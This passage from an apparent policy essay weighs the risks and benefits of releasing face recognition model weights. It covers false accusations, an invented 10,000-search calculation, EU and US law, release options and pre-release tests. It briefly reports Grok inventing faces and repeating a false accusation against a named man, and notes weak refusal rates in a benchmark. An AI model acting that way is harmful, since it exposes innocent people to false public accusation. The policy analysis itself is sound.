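The crowds that accused Sunil Tripathi and the Chicago firefighter used no face search, so withholding every face encoder would not have prevented either accusation. No account of the well-known cases describes a volunteer who ran a downloaded encoder and then published a wrong name. People seem to publish names because a crime has frightened or angered them and an audience is waiting.

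A model could still lead to new cases, because a face search can return people like Robert Dillon who have no connection to the place. The cases since 2013 don't show how often volunteers with downloaded software would accuse such people.

Much of the documented harm has come from hosted tools. Grok made the invented faces and repeated the accusation against Michael Mallinson, PimEyes exposed Cher Scarlett, and police forces ran the searches behind the known wrongful arrests. Hosting a tool also doesn't ensure that its users are trained. A US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka counted nearly 60,000 face searches by untrained staff in seven agencies. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

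The value of hosting therefore depends on the operator, though a court or regulator can at least order a hosted service to change, which is not possible with downloaded copies.

Some points of control remain after weights are published. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that run open models for others. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be subject to legal demands. Neither monitoring by hosting companies nor legal demands on data centres would help much with a face encoder that runs on a laptop.

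### An illustration with 10,000 searches

Some invented figures can show how the premises combine. Suppose a release leads to 10,000 searches that would not otherwise have taken place. The person sought is absent from half of them, 57 percent of users accept a wrong face in those searches, and 1 in 100 of these users publishes the name:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.57 × 0.01 = 28.5

About 28 people would then face a false public accusation. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles this estimate, so the numbers that could be furthest from the truth matter most. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

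| Assumption | Starting value | Low value | People falsely named | High value | People falsely named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added searches | 10,000 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 million | 2,850 |
| Person absent | 50% | 20% | 11 | 95% | 54 |
| User accepts a wrong face | 57% | 28% | 14 | 74% | 37 |
| User publishes the name | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 10 | 285 |

The result depends most on the number of added searches and the share of users who publish, and nobody has measured either. Psychologists have studied in some detail how often people accept a wrong face, but that rate can change the result only a little. Even if every search lacked the right person and every user accepted a wrong face, the total would rise only to 100.

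Searches that include the right person also do harm. In Naser and colleagues' study, participants chose the right face from 58 percent of such lists and a wrong one from 20 percent, averaged across the groups. At the same publishing rate, the other 5,000 searches would lead to about ten more false accusations and correctly expose 29 strangers. Some of those strangers might be wanted criminals, and others might be women a user photographed on a train.

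A more accurate model could lead to more false accusations. If it halved the share of users who accepted a wrong face but was so useful that people ran three times as many searches, the number of people falsely accused would rise from 28 to about 43.

The calculation also assumes that each search uses a different picture, but after a shooting, thousands of people search with the same one. If they use the same encoder on similar galleries, they will tend to get the same lookalike. The 28 accusations might then fall on one or two people, who would seem to have many independent accusers.

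### What people gain from open weights

Research on bias is the best-documented benefit. Cuellar and colleagues could measure ArcFace's errors by race and sex because they could run it as often as they liked, without a vendor's permission. Cooper and Farid needed ArcFace and AdaFace to test invented faces. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, questioned whether reported accuracy holds for the poor-quality images of partly hidden faces found in criminal cases, which matters directly to defendants. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies often retire their hosted models. Tracing the causes of a bias usually also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

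A tool that identified which friend had just come into the room would be useful to blind people. OpenAI's refusals to identify people applied to blind users too. An open model running on a phone could compare faces with an album of people who had agreed to be in it, without having to send any pictures off the phone.

Historians and human rights investigators also have reasons to want their own copy of a model. A wrong name on a Civil War portrait harms nobody alive, though it can mislead descendants and collectors. An investigator with footage of a massacre may not want to send witnesses' faces to a company. A hosted service can also block whole countries, as PimEyes had done with 27 by 2023. Kapoor and colleagues list this independence among the advantages of open models, because users can decide for themselves what a model should do.

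Scrutiny of officials is the most contested benefit. Police forces can already buy face search, and open weights would give some of the same power to the people they police. Activists who named masked immigration agents saw doing so as a way to hold them accountable. But the same model would also help someone who wanted to harass a police officer's family, and the developer cannot allow one use and prevent the other. Naming an officer doesn't always require face search, since the Star Tribune identified Jonathan Ross through court records.

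NTIA applies its test to benefits as well as risks, which weakens arguments on both sides. The researchers who studied bias and the enthusiasts who identify old portraits already have usable encoders, so a new model that is no better adds little harm or benefit. A much better model adds more of both, and Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot be used to weigh the harm against the benefit.

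### What the law says about open models

The EU AI Act treats a model differently from a complete system. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. Systems that identify people at a distance without their involvement are on the Act's high-risk list. The exemption also excludes companies that make money from their open-source product, for example by selling technical support, according to Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024).

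General-purpose models have separate rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that developers of open general-purpose models are exempt only from drawing up technical documentation and from informing companies that build on the model. These exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones.

| What someone publishes | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
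|---|---|
| The weights of a face encoder alone | Probably no specific duty, since it is neither a complete system nor general-purpose |
| A complete tool for identifying people at a distance | High-risk rules, with no open-source exemption |
| A tool that builds a face database by untargeted scraping | Banned, open source or not |
| An open general-purpose model that can also name faces | General-purpose rules, less two documentation duties |

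No court seems to have tested the interpretation in the first row. The third row is the ban that may cover PimEyes. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator responsible for the ban, gives the example of a tool that indiscriminately collects faces from social media into a database of several billion images. European law therefore applies mainly to the gallery and the finished product.

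The United States has gone less far. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some models later. NTIA conceded that its report gave little insight into future releases. It also saw a problem with waiting for proof of harm, which might appear only after a model was public. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report.

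The American debate has since shifted to Chinese models. In July, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using them. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opposes such bans and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A letter of 24 July against premature restrictions had more than 270 signatories by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open models a national priority.

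Restrictions would also face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could carry out a ban. A ban would be hardest to enforce against a face encoder small enough to fit on an old memory stick.

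Other countries' choices also matter because people can download models from anywhere, and many of the most capable open models are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government has not decided how to balance its support for open models against its wish for control. The debate in both countries has mostly concerned cyberattacks, competition and national security. No government seems to have decided specifically whether developers may publish models that identify faces.

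### Five ways to release a model

A developer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Option | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Every use, including a ready-made gallery if the developer includes one |
| Identities filtered from training data | Naming famous people from memory | Comparing faces, and learning new names with further training |
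| Staged access | Use by the general public at first | Leaks, and misuse by approved users |
| Hosted use with refusal | Most casual requests, if the operator enforces the rule | Requests that get past the refusal |
| Weights without a gallery | Immediate searches for strangers | Searches of any gallery the user can collect |

Filtering suits a general vision-language model. The developer removes names from the captions of training pictures so that the model doesn't learn to link faces to names. Users lose little, since most of them want the model to describe scenes or read documents, though it can't name the politician in a news photograph. But filtering does not remove the ability to compare faces, since Qwen3-VL-8B could match most of the AI-generated faces in Shahgir and colleagues' test. Users can also add names later, as Miao and colleagues did. Filtering makes no sense for a dedicated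 encoder, which stores no names and exists to tell people apart.

Staged access means giving the weights to vetted researchers first, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. NTIA describes stages that can last weeks, months or years. Staged access serves research on bias well but delays every other use. It also depends on approved users not sharing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, whose restrictions on users failed in March 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

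Hosting a model and refusing requests to identify people gives the developer the most control and still allows exceptions. An operator could let blind users enrol friends who consent, and refuse everyone else's requests to name a face. The operator would have to check consent, which PimEyes does with a tick box, and would hold sensitive pictures. Refusals are also unreliable, since GPT-5 declined fewer than half of the requests in MultiPriv.

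Releasing weights without a gallery is roughly what InsightFace did with ArcFace. This approach gives researchers what they need but does not protect a small group whose pictures are easy to collect. It will also protect other people less if encoders become good enough for home-built search engines.

### What to measure before release

A developer should run the decisive tests before releasing a model's weights, because the release can't be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about open models in general. For the same reason, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, gives more weight than OpenAI's previous releases did to harm beyond what existing technology makes possible. The researchers also trained their open model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested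 it. A developer of a vision model could do the same by removing the model's refusals and teaching it new faces.

**Absent-target error** should come first, since it produces the false names. The developer searches galleries of several sizes for people who are not in them and counts how often the software returns somebody at the default threshold, with separate counts for different groups of people. A large test is easy to run, because pictures of 25,000 different people make about 312 million pairs. If none of those pairs produced a false match, the true rate would probably be below one in 100 million, though this is a rough guide because the pairs are not fully independent. For a vision-language model, the developer should also show it unknown faces and count how often it gives a name instead of saying that it doesn't know.

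**Poor pictures** need the same tests. Cuellar and colleagues changed one factor at a time, but security footage often shows a face that is dark, blurred and turned away at once. A developer should combine these faults in the tests, use real footage as well as artificial faces, and publish a threshold for each level of quality. If no safe threshold exists for very bad pictures, the software could refuse by default to compare them, although a user with the code could remove that check.

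**User behaviour** is the hardest to test and the most informative. The developer could give one group of volunteers the tools that anyone can already get, and another group those tools plus the new model. Both groups would try to name people who had agreed to take part, some of whom are missing from every available gallery. The difference in how often the two groups settle on a wrong person would directly measure part of the marginal risk. Detecting a difference as large as that between 28 and 41 percent would take about 200 volunteers per group if each searched for one person who is missing from the galleries.

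A trial of that size could not measure how often people publish a wrong name. If 1 in 100 of the people who settled on a wrong name published it, a group of 200 would probably include at most one such person. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also behave better than people at home after a shooting. A hosted version with real users would give a better estimate of the two numbers that matter most in the illustration, because its operator could record searches and follow up complaints for several months.
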